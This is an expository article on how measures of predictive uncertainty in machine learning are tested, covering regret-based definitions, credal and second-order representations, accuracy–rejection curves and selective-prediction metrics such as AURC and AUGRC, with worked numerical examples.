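# Testing measures of uncertainty by rejection, out-of-distribution detection and human disagreement

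## What an uncertainty measure claims and why it cannot be checked directly

An uncertainty measure is a rule that turns a machine-learning model's output for one input into a number, with a higher number meaning a less certain prediction. People want these numbers so they can decide when to rely on a model. A clinic, for example, can send cases with high values to a doctor for review. The field of uncertainty quantification has produced many such measures, but choosing among them remains difficult because nobody can observe how uncertain a prediction truly is. A weather service can check a forecast temperature against a thermometer, but researchers have no such reading for uncertainty, so they test each measure on a task and treat success as evidence that it works.

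### One classifier and one image

Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs assigns a blurred photograph probability 0.55 of being a cat and 0.45 of being a dog. These probabilities are the model's predictive distribution, written $q$. The photograph is ambiguous, and if a great many people labelled it, nine in ten would answer cat and one in ten dog. Those shares, 0.9 and 0.1, are the true label distribution at this input, written $p$.

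A loss assigns each prediction a penalty that depends on the observed label. Given a loss, we can define three quantities, written here in the notation of *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026). The conditional risk $T$ is the expected loss of the model's prediction at this input, over labels drawn from $p$. The Bayes risk $A$ is the expected loss of the best prediction that someone who knows $p$ could make. The regret $E = T - A$ is the part of the expected loss that comes from the model's imperfect knowledge.

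Paplhám and colleagues work out the regret for exactly this case, 0.9 against 0.55, under three common losses. Their formulas give the other two columns as well:

| Loss | Bayes risk $A$ | Regret $E$ | Conditional risk $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (in nats) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Brier loss | 0.18 | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Its Bayes risk is the entropy of $p$, and its regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_y p(y)\log(p(y)/q(y))$, which grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. The Brier loss is the squared distance between $q$ and a vector with a one at the label that occurred and zeros elsewhere, and its regret is the squared distance between $q$ and $p$. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Its regret is zero here because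 cat is the most probable class under both $q$ and $p$. If the model's probability for cat fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the model would predict dog, and the zero-one regret would rise from 0 to 0.8, while the log-loss regret would rise only from 0.29 to 0.45. The true uncertainty of a prediction is therefore defined only relative to a loss.

In the field's usual terms, aleatoric uncertainty is the part due to randomness in the labels, and its true value is $A$. Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to what the model has not learned, and $E$ is one way to define it precisely. Total uncertainty combines the two, and its true value is $T$.

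The phrase "one precise reading" needs some defence, because researchers disagree about the other readings. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects seven schools of thought whose main principles conflict. One dispute concerns a model that is too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Some authors count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data will never remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model class would. The regret settles this dispute by definition, because it compares the model with a predictor who knows $p$, whatever the model class, so the straight line's error is part of $E$.

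*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Where training data are sparse, a model may hit the right answer by luck, and its regret is then near zero even though the data gave no grounds for confidence. The paper proposes averaging the model's loss over all the functions that remain plausible given the sample, so that a lucky guess still counts as uncertain. This seems the better account of ignorance, but regret measures the error the model actually makes, which is what affects somebody who acts on the prediction. Neither quantity can be computed for an ordinary image classifier, because regret requires the true label distribution and the averaged loss requires a correct list, with weights, of the functions that might be true.

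### From a model's beliefs to a number

A single predictive distribution cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A model may assign a probability of 0.55 to cat because its training data contained thousands of similar photographs, 55 percent of them labelled cat, or because the data contained nothing similar. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to training, which keeps one hypothesis and discards the others. To express epistemic uncertainty, the learner has to keep several hypotheses. There are two main ways to do this.

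A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over label distributions. In practice it often comes from an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same data, whose outputs are weighted equally. A credal set is a closed convex set of label distributions that the learner considers plausible for the input. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The set assigns no weights to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build both representations from the same networks, so that a difference in results cannot come from a better classifier for one of them. Their credal set contains every distribution in which the probability of each class lies between the smallest and largest values that the networks give for that class.

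Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to the label "cat" for the photograph. The second-order distribution gives each of these values a weight of one third, and its mean is 0.6. The credal set is the interval [0.4, 0.8]. Four measures of epistemic uncertainty recur in the experiments, and three of them use entropy or a related quantity. Entropy is zero when one label is certain and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely.

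- Mutual information applies to the second-order distribution: the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Here it is 0.971 − 0.888 = 0.083 bits, and it would be zero if the three networks agreed.
- The entropy difference is the largest entropy of any distribution in the credal set minus the smallest. The interval contains 0.5, so here it is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.
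- The generalized Hartley measure sums, over all sets of labels, the logarithm of the number of labels in the set, with weights derived from the lowest probabilities that the credal set allows. With two classes it reduces to the width of the interval, 0.4.
- The total-variation diameter is the largest distance between two members of the credal set, where distance means the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of labels. Here it is also 0.4.

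González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, take half of that diameter as epistemic uncertainty and add matching measures of the other two kinds. For two classes, with the probability of cat anywhere in $[a, b]$, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Whoever predicts cat errs, in the worst case the set allows, with probability $1-a = 0.6$. Whoever predicts dog errs in the worst case with probability $b = 0.8$. Total uncertainty is the smaller of the two:

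$$\min(1-a,\, b) = \min(0.6,\, 0.8) = 0.6.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty has no single value for a credal set, because the members differ in how random they are. If the true probability were 0.8, the best prediction would fail one time in five; if it were 0.5, one time in two. The possible values run from 0.2 to 0.5, and the lower end is

$$\min(a,\, 1-b) = \min(0.4,\, 0.2) = 0.2.$$

Epistemic uncertainty is $(b-a)/2 = 0.2$, so the total of 0.6 equals the lower aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic one. With this normalisation, the aleatoric and epistemic values do not simply add up to the total, unlike $A$ and $E$, which add up to $T$.

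A measure's ranking of inputs matters more than its absolute values, and different measures can rank the same inputs differently. The intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0.8, 1.0] are both 0.2 wide, so generalized Hartley and the diameter each assign them equal uncertainty. The entropy difference is 0.03 bits for the first interval and 0.72 for the second, because entropy is nearly flat around one half and steep near certainty. González-García and colleagues regard the entropy difference as a leftover from subtraction that lacks a clear meaning of its own. Kirchhof and colleagues give a starker example for second-order distributions, in which a learner has narrowed the probability of one class to two equally likely candidates, exactly 0 and exactly 1. Mutual information is then at its maximum of one bit, because the two candidates give opposite predictions. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty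 by the number of remaining candidates would say this learner has almost none. They would assign the most uncertainty to a belief spread evenly over all values between 0 and 1, for which mutual information is only 0.28 bits.

All these measures are computed from the learner's beliefs, and none of them uses the true distribution $p$. Paplhám and colleagues show that if the learner is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs all candidate models by the rules of probability and predicts with their weighted average, then mutual information equals the log-loss regret expected under the learner's own beliefs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) extends this construction to other losses, which gives zero-one and Brier versions of mutual information.

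An expected regret is only as accurate as the beliefs used to compute it. If all three networks had put 0.55 on cat when the true probability was 0.9, mutual information would be zero, but the actual log-loss regret would still be 0.29 nats. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes this criticism of much of the literature. It argues that mutual information estimates how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off. A model's uncertainty about a prediction is a separate quantity from its performance on that prediction, so a link between the two has to be demonstrated.

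### What one label can settle

The direct way to show it would be to compute $T$, $A$ and $E$ at each test input and compare them with the measure. Standard test sets hold one label per input. Say that the label for the blurred photograph is dog. The model picked cat, so its zero-one loss is 1. The label is compatible with each of these states of the world:

| True probability of cat | $T$ | $A$ | $E$ | Why the model erred |
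|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | bad luck |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | a coin toss that nobody could call |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | mostly ignorance |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ignorance |

A correct prediction is no more informative, since the label cat can also occur in the first three rows. On its own, a label rules out only a case in which it could not have occurred. The label dog is nine times as probable in the third row as in the first, so it gives some reason to suspect ignorance. How much reason depends on how common each row was to begin with, which is itself in question.

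For $T$, the luck averages out over a whole test set, so the mean loss estimates the mean conditional risk. This is why test accuracy is informative. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) similarly connects probabilities for individuals to experience through the frequency of the event over many forecasts. But averaging does not reveal how $T$ splits into its parts. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which half the individuals have probability 1 of some outcome and half have probability 0, but no efficient computation can tell who belongs to which half. A model that gives everyone a probability of one half has to guess, and errs half the time. All of that error is regret, since someone who knew the true probabilities would never err. If everyone's true probability were instead one half, the model would err just as often, but none of the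 error would be regret, and no feasible analysis could distinguish the recorded outcomes from those in the first case.

Without assumptions about the data distribution, more data of the same kind do not help. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies confidence intervals for the label probability at a new input when no exact input ever repeats. If an interval must be valid for every possible data distribution, its expected length has a lower limit that does not depend on the sample size. When the true probability is one half everywhere, the limit for a 90 percent interval is 0.9, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

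Every classifier gets around the theorem by assuming that inputs close together have similar label probabilities, so neighbours can stand in for repeated observations of the same input. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes this as a regularity assumption. It works well for training a model, but using it to check an uncertainty measure is nearly circular, because computing the regret of $q$ requires an estimate of $p$ that is clearly better than $q$, and anyone who had such an estimate would use it as the model. Real repeated observations avoid this circularity. Bengs and colleagues contrast the usual situation with tossing one coin many times, where relative frequencies give a solid estimate. Similarly, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that valid intervals can shrink once the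 number of distinct inputs is small enough relative to the square of the sample size. A few image datasets have many human labels for each picture.

Even those datasets provide true values only for $p$, and through it for $T$, $A$ and $E$, but not for the second-order distribution. Bengs and colleagues point out that no sample from a "true" second-order distribution could exist even in principle, since $p$ at a given input is a constant. A second-order distribution describes a learner's beliefs, so two learners with different prior assumptions can arrive at different distributions from the same data without either making a mistake.

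### The form of a proxy test

Many authors in the field state the difficulty openly and turn to tasks because of it. Wang and colleagues, González-García and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues all introduce their experiments with a remark that true uncertainty is unavailable. A proxy test is a task whose result stands in for the missing comparison, and the argument behind it has the same form each time:

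1. The measure does well on the task.
2. A measure can do well on the task only if it tracks the intended uncertainty.
3. So the measure tracks the intended uncertainty.

Experiments establish the first premise, usually competently. Their results still need some care, because a score depends on both the measure and the model. González-García and colleagues note that a single miscalibrated ensemble member can distort their measures, which rely on the extreme points of the credal set. The second premise is the crucial one, and no score on the task can support it, however high, because it is a claim about the task itself. It fails if a quantity unrelated to the intended uncertainty would also earn a high score.

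If a measure fails a task, we can conclude that it does not track the intended uncertainty only by assuming that any measure that did track it would succeed. Wizgall and colleagues doubt both this assumption and its converse. They argue that a perfect epistemic estimate need not solve the task, and that success on the task does not establish that an estimate is correct. They add that without a true value to compare against, the task can come to define epistemic uncertainty without anyone noticing, which makes the first assumption true by definition and the test uninformative.

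The second premise is unnecessary when the task is the whole purpose. If a hospital wants a score that identifies the scans its model will misread, a measure that does so on representative scans is good for that hospital, regardless of what it tracks. The software library *probly* (2026) follows this approach, evaluating uncertainty with a metric for each task rather than as a single abstract quality. Most papers that propose a measure aim for the stronger conclusion that it captures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty as such, which requires the second premise.

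Three tests supply much of the evidence. In a rejection test, the model abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the experimenter checks whether accuracy on the rest improves. In out-of-distribution detection, the measure must give higher values to inputs from an unfamiliar source than to inputs like the training data. The third test compares the measure with how much human labellers disagree on each input.

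## Accuracy–rejection curves

Researchers usually present a rejection test as a curve. They need a trained model, a test set with one label per input, and the uncertainty measure under study. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Compute the measure for every test input.
2. Sort the inputs from the most to the least uncertain.
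3. Reject a share $r$ of them from the top of the list.
4. Compute the model's accuracy on the rest, then repeat with a larger $r$.

The accuracy–rejection curve plots this accuracy against $r$. The scores affect the curve only by ranking the inputs, so doubling or squaring every (positive) score leaves it unchanged.

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed the curves for choosing between classifiers of gene-expression data, where giving no diagnosis can be safer than giving a doubtful one. A user who needs a certain accuracy picks the classifier that reaches it with the fewest rejections, while one who can tolerate a certain rejection rate picks the classifier with the highest curve at that rate. The chosen classifier may not be the most accurate one when nothing is rejected. In one of Nadeem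 and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, a support vector machine classified about 87 percent of all inputs correctly and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) about 85 percent, but the forest was more accurate when each could reject half the inputs.

In *FR3*, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009) used the curves to test uncertainty scores instead of classifiers. FR3 is a rule-based classifier that gives each prediction two scores: a degree of conflict, which is high when rules for two different classes both apply, and a degree of ignorance, which is high when no rule applies. They reasoned that if a score reliably measures uncertainty, accuracy should improve when the classifier abstains above some threshold. Abstaining on high conflict improved accuracy on all 30 datasets, and abstaining on high ignorance improved it on 29. The paper calls the curves "so-called" accuracy–rejection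 curves, so the name was already in use.

Their plots have the confidence threshold on the horizontal axis, not the share of rejected inputs. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that this makes models hard to compare. One network may assign a confidence above 0.9 to a tenth of its inputs and another to nearly all of them, so the same threshold compares the first network's accuracy on a small, easy subset with the second's accuracy on almost the whole test set. Rejecting the same share of inputs for each model avoids most of this problem.

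### Ten inputs and three errors

Suppose a model classifies ten test inputs and gets three wrong. When the inputs are ranked from most to least uncertain, the errors come 1st, 2nd and 5th under measure U, and 2nd, 6th and 9th under measure V. The last column gives the best possible curve, for a score that ranks all three errors first.

| Inputs rejected | Accuracy under U | Accuracy under V | Best possible |
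|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The baseline is random rejection. A random subset of the test set has the same accuracy on average as the whole set, so the expected curve is flat at 0.70. The curve for U stays above that line from the first rejection onwards, while the curve for V fluctuates around it and is below it after five rejections. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the best possible curve is $a/(1-r)$ until it reaches 1 at $r = 1-a$, when the last error is rejected.

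Even a perfect measure of conditional risk would usually fall short of that curve, because some errors are due to chance. If a model predicts two fair coin tosses and gets one right, no measure computed before the tosses could reliably rank the wrong prediction as riskier than the right one. The best possible curve is therefore an upper bound that requires knowing the outcomes, and the gap below it reflects both chance and flaws in the measure.

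U's curve dips between the second rejection and the fourth because the inputs rejected there were correctly classified. While errors remain, rejecting a correctly classified input lowers the accuracy on the rest. So when inputs are rejected one at a time, every curve except the best possible one falls somewhere. Over a longer stretch, the curve rises if the rejected inputs have a higher error rate than those that remain, and falls if they have a lower one. Nadeem and colleagues cite a 1970 result by C. K. Chow showing that in the ideal case, with exact knowledge of the label probabilities, the error rate declines steadily as the rejection rate grows. Experimenters who expect a rising curve rely on this ideal case, while allowing for noise from a finite test set.

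### Ties and small remainders

Many scores produce exact ties. For instance, each of the epistemic measures introduced earlier is zero whenever every member of an ensemble gives the same distribution, which may happen for many inputs. The order within a tie is arbitrary, but it affects the curve. Suppose V gave the same value to the inputs in places 5 to 8, which are three correct predictions and one error. After five rejections, the accuracy would be 0.80 if the error were rejected first and 0.60 otherwise, with an average of 0.65 over all orders. González-García and colleagues break ties by the original order of the samples. This does no harm as long as an input's position in the file is unrelated to its difficulty, but the two may be related if the file is sorted by class.

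Chance affects the curve most at its right-hand end, where few inputs are left. With $m$ inputs left and an accuracy of $a$, the standard error of the estimate is about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/m}$. For an accuracy of 0.95, that is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs left and 2.2 points with 100. V's jump from 0.50 to 1.0 at the ninth rejection depends on a single input. At full rejection no inputs are left, and Nadeem and colleagues set the accuracy there to 100 percent, so all curves end at the same point. All curves for one model also start at the same point, so measures tend to separate further right, where the estimates are less precise.

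Ignorance failed on only one dataset in Hühn and Hüllermeier's experiments, and that result depends on six instances, too few to support a conclusion about the measure. The dataset has 48 instances, and accuracy fell from 36.8 to 35.5 percent when the classifier, FR3, abstained on six of them. These figures imply that FR3 was right on those six a little under half the time, which is better than its average.

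### Credal measures under the test

Hüllermeier and colleagues applied the test to credal sets in the binary case, where each set is an interval $[a, b]$. They trained random forests of 100 trees on nine standard datasets, using 70 percent of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the curves over 100 random splits. They computed all the measures from the same forests. The measures included the largest and smallest entropy in the credal set, the width $b-a$, and the two-class measures $\min(1-a, b)$ and $\min(a, 1-b)$ from the previous section, which they proposed in the same paper.

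Most of the curves rose well, but two stayed visibly below the others. Both belonged to measures calculated by subtraction. These were the entropy difference, used to measure epistemic uncertainty, and the largest entropy minus the width, used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The authors judged the curves by eye and considered the results clear without further numerical analysis.

The two measures rank errors badly for different reasons. The entropy difference puts [0.8, 1.0] above [0.4, 0.6], as noted earlier, so it rejects an input whose most probable class is not in doubt before one for which either class could be the more probable. The subtracted aleatoric measure fails most clearly under complete ignorance. For the interval [0, 1], the largest entropy is one bit and the width is 1, so the measure is zero. The selector therefore rejects inputs about which the forest gives no information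 last, after an input with a precise probability of 0.9, which has an aleatoric value of 0.47 bits under the same formula.

Hüllermeier and colleagues conclude that measures with better mathematical properties also perform better in practice. The evidence supports this for finding errors, but it is less clear that the entropy difference fails as a measure of uncertainty. In the same paper, they argue that the width expresses uncertainty about the true probability, while the entropy difference expresses uncertainty about how random the label is, and they call both meaningful. The entropy difference could therefore measure the second kind of uncertainty well and still be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

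González-García and colleagues extended the comparison to more than two classes. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built credal sets from pretrained networks of different designs and found their total-variation measures competitive with the older ones. Their broader experiment used 64 tabular datasets from the KEEL repository. For each dataset, they trained ten random forests with randomly chosen settings and combined their predictions by vote. They repeated this on ten random splits, with 30 percent of the data for testing.

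They summarise each curve by two numbers. The first is the area under it, in percent, for which a random score would on average get the model's plain accuracy. The second is the monotonicity ratio, the share of steps at which the curve does not fall when they divide it into 30 bins. In the ten-input example, with one input per step, U has a ratio of 7 in 9 and V of 3 in 9. These are the results for the 59 datasets with at most ten classes, each with its standard deviation across datasets:

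| Kind of uncertainty | Measure | Area | Monotonicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Largest entropy | 88.4 ± 10.3 | 73.0 ± 16.2 |
| Total | Total variation | 88.6 ± 10.2 | 73.2 ± 16.2 |
| Aleatoric | Smallest entropy | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6 ± 15.1 |
| Aleatoric | Total variation | 89.2 ± 9.5 | 77.6 ± 15.0 |
| Aleatoric | Largest entropy minus Hartley | 83.8 ± 11.5 | 52.4 ± 18.6 |
| Epistemic | Generalized Hartley | 87.1 ± 11.5 | 65.9 ± 17.5 |
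| Epistemic | Total variation | 86.8 ± 12.0 | 64.6 ± 17.9 |
| Epistemic | Entropy difference | 79.5 ± 17.0 | 46.7 ± 23.0 |

The two subtracted measures come last, as they did in the binary study. The average curve for the entropy difference falls at more than half of its steps. On the five datasets with more than ten classes, the entropy difference has an area under the curve of 84.5, compared with 89.8 for total variation. The generalized Hartley measure is missing for these datasets because the computation it requires roughly triples with each additional class.

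The standard deviation across datasets is large mostly because some datasets are easier than others, and an easy dataset raises the area for every measure. It is therefore a misleading basis for judging the gap of 7.3 points between total variation and the entropy difference, which is well inside one standard deviation. González-García and colleagues count two measures as tied if their means differ by no more than one standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of datasets. For the entropy difference this is 17.0/√59, or 2.2 points, so the gap is more than three times as large. Hartley and total variation, 0.3 points apart, are tied. The best comparison would average the differences between two measures on each dataset, which removes the variation in difficulty altogether.

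The monotonicity ratio can be inflated on small datasets. The smallest of the 64 datasets has 80 samples, which leaves about 24 test inputs for 30 bins. Some steps therefore reject no inputs, so the curve stays level, and these steps count as successes in the ratio.

Ranked by area, the best aleatoric measures in the table beat the measures of total uncertainty, which in turn beat the epistemic ones. This order more likely reflects how closely each kind of score relates to the forests' mistakes on these data than how well each score captures its own kind of uncertainty.

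### From the shape of a curve to a verdict

Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, expect accuracy to rise steadily with the rejection rate if a measure captures predictive uncertainty well. They therefore take rising curves as a sign that a measure is meaningful. This inference is common, but their own results include a case that casts some doubt on it.

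The task is to label the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning papers in a citation network to subject areas. An existing model, the Graph Posterior Network, predicts a second-order distribution for each node from the node's own features, and expresses the evidence as counts for each class. It then blends the counts of nearby nodes. If one neighbour's counts strongly favour class A and another's strongly favour class B, the blend gives high confidence that the two classes are about equally likely. Damke and Hüllermeier instead average the second-order distributions themselves. Here the average has two peaks, one for each neighbour's prediction, so the conflict shows up as epistemic uncertainty.

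They drew curves for five measures on six graphs. With the new model and mutual information, accuracy unexpectedly dropped at high rejection rates on three graphs, so the nodes with the lowest scores included too many errors. Accuracy kept rising under two other epistemic measures, one based on the counts and one on the spread of the second-order distribution.

Damke and Hüllermeier suspect that mutual information itself causes the problem. In one of their examples, a belief with two narrow peaks near 0.09 and 0.91 has mutual information of about 0.57 bits, roughly twice that of an evenly spread belief. A selector that uses mutual information would therefore reject a node whose belief has narrowed to two candidate answers and keep one whose belief is evenly spread. This hypothesis is plausible, and one could test it by checking whether the nodes with the lowest scores really have flat distributions.

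The drop could have other causes. The second-order distributions may be wrong, so that a node surrounded by confident but mistaken neighbours gets a low score under any measure of spread, although the continued rise in accuracy under the other two measures suggests that this is not the full explanation. The remaining errors may also come from randomness in the labels, which mutual information is not meant to detect. Suppose half of a test set is fair coin tosses that the model knows to be fair. The labels in the other half are deterministic, but the model has seen little data there and gets 90 percent of them right without being sure of any. Under log loss, the regret is zero on the coin tosses and positive on the rest, so a perfect measure of regret rejects the second half first, and accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A falling curve is therefore evidence against using a measure for rejection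 on those data, but it does not by itself show that the measure fails to capture epistemic uncertainty.

In a study of binary classification by Hüllermeier and colleagues, measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all produced good accuracy–rejection curves, so a good curve does not show which of the three a measure captures.

The curve also depends on the ensemble used to compute the measure. González-García and colleagues built credal sets for two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, from predictors that fit the training data to varying degrees. All three of their total-variation measures gave rising curves. When they added one member that assigns probability 1 to the same class for every image, the curves for total and epistemic uncertainty fell instead of rising.

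The reversal follows from how the measure is calculated. Total uncertainty under total variation is one minus the highest guaranteed probability of any class, where a class's guaranteed probability is the lowest that any member gives it. The new member gives zero to every class except one fixed class, so only that class can have a guaranteed probability above zero. Suppose two images belong to other classes. If the sensible members are nearly sure of the right answer on the first and leave 0.01 for the fixed class, total uncertainty is 0.99. If they hesitate on the second and leave 0.20, it is 0.80. The selector therefore rejects the clear image and keeps the doubtful one. The formula was the same in both runs, so judging the measure alone requires results from several kinds of model.

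### The model's accuracy in the curve

When two curves come from different models, the more accurate model's curve starts higher, regardless of how good its uncertainty scores are. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.90 and random uncertainty scores, while another has an accuracy of 0.82 and scores that raise it to 0.89 at 50 percent rejection. The first curve is flat because its scores are uninformative, yet it lies above the second from 0 to 50 percent rejection. This suits the curves' original purpose, which was to help people choose the classifier with the best combination of accuracy and rejection. But the difference in base accuracy is a confound when comparing how well each model's uncertainty scores identify its errors.

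The graph study has this problem. Damke and Hüllermeier report that the new model matches or beats the old one at almost all rejection rates, apart from the drops under mutual information, and they take this as support for their treatment of conflicting neighbours. But the new model also classifies more accurately on some of the graphs. In a related experiment in the same paper, which left some classes out of training, it correctly labelled 90.3 percent of the nodes from the remaining classes on a graph of computer products, compared with 82.2 and 84.5 percent for the two versions of the old model. On a large citation graph, the figures were 63.4 percent for the new model and 55.4 and 56.9 percent for the old ones. Gaps of that size would lift the whole curve even if the uncertainty scores were no better. On three of the other graphs, the accuracies were within about a percentage point of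 each other, so the curves there are better evidence about the scores.

Ashukha and colleagues point to a related difficulty with tests of how well a score separates a model's errors from its correct predictions. Each model makes its own errors, so the detection problem differs between models. Holding the predictor fixed and varying only the measure, as both studies of credal measures did, avoids this. All the curves then start at the same accuracy, and any gap between them comes from the order in which inputs are rejected.

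High base accuracy makes measures hard to compare even with one fixed predictor, because it leaves little room for their curves to differ. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, a random score already gives an expected accuracy of 98 percent at every rejection rate, and no measure can beat it by more than two points. In Hühn and Hüllermeier's results, rejecting the 27 percent of handwritten digits with the most conflict raised accuracy from 98.1 to 99.9 percent. On one of the German weather datasets, where the task is to name the federal state that a measurement came from, rejecting 91 percent of inputs raised it from 43.4 to 57.1 percent. The second gain is more than seven times as large in percentage points, but the first rejection cut the error rate by about 95 percent, from 1.9 to 0.1 percent, while the second cut it by only a quarter. An average of accuracy gains over many datasets,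 such as the areas for the KEEL repository, is therefore influenced most by datasets on which the model was poor to begin with.

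## Summarising selective prediction in one number

Accuracy–rejection curves often cross, and a benchmark with a dozen measures and several datasets produces too many to judge by eye, so researchers summarise each curve in one number. Most of these numbers come from work on selective prediction, in which a model may abstain. This work plots selective risk, the average loss on the accepted inputs, against coverage, the share of inputs accepted. Under zero-one loss, selective risk is one minus the accuracy on the accepted inputs, so the risk–coverage curve is the accuracy–rejection curve rotated by half a turn. Papers in this area usually rank inputs by a confidence score, which is an uncertainty measure with the order reversed.

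### The numbers in use

Sort $n$ test inputs from the most to the least confident, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction at place $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The area under the risk–coverage curve, AURC, averages the selective risk $R_k$ over every possible number $k$ of accepted inputs:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i.$$

A lower AURC is better. Apart from details of the integration, AURC is one minus the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, so the areas that González-García and colleagues reported for their credal measures give the same information.

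AURC depends both on how many errors the model makes and on where the score ranks them. If the score ranks inputs at random, AURC equals the model's error rate on average. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that an AURC of 0.05 can therefore come from a random score on a model that errs 5 percent of the time or from a perfect score on a model that errs about 30 percent of the time.

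Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, had tried to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of the best possible order, which ranks all errors last. On a large test set with error rate $r$, that order has an AURC of about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. The difference is the excess AURC. It still depends on accuracy, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) objected in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. A random score has an excess of about 0.05 on a model with 5 percent errors and 0.18 on a model with 20 percent, although it is equally uninformative on both. Cattelan and Silva's normalized AURC divides by this random excess:

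$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}.$$

It is 0 for the best order and averages 1 for a random order. It can exceed 1 when a score does worse than chance.

The AUROC for error detection is the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so its definition does not include the error rate. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

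Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area, AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of the accepted ones. To interpret it, draw one input at random and set the threshold at the confidence of a second. AUGRC is the probability that the model gets the first input wrong and the selector accepts it. With $a$ for the model's accuracy, it has a closed form:

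$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first is the amount added by errors that rank above correct predictions. AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5, and it falls when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

### Two errors among ten inputs

Suppose a model gets two of ten inputs wrong, and two confidence scores each rank the inputs from most to least confident. Score 1 ranks the errors 1st and 10th, and score 2 ranks them 5th and 6th.

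| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Random order, on average | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
| Excess AURC | 0.272 | 0.118 | 0.169 | 0 |
| Normalized AURC | 1.61 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both scores are exactly as good as chance by AUROC and AUGRC, but by AURC, score 1 is much worse than chance and score 2 is clearly better.

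This is because selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs. An error at place $k$ adds $1/j$ to the selective risk at every $j$ from $k$ to $n$, so it contributes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$ to AURC, which is 0.293 at place 1, 0.085 at place 5, 0.065 at place 6 and 0.010 at place 10. The confident error at place 1 accounts for nearly all of score 1's AURC. In AUGRC, each accepted error adds $1/n$ to the risk however many inputs the selector accepts, so an error's contribution to the area falls in equal steps from 0.10 at place 1 to 0.01 at place 10. The two pairs of errors contribute equally to AUGRC, since 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.06 + 0.05.

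The risks at individual coverages show what the averages hide:

| Coverage | Selective risk, score 1 | Selective risk, score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
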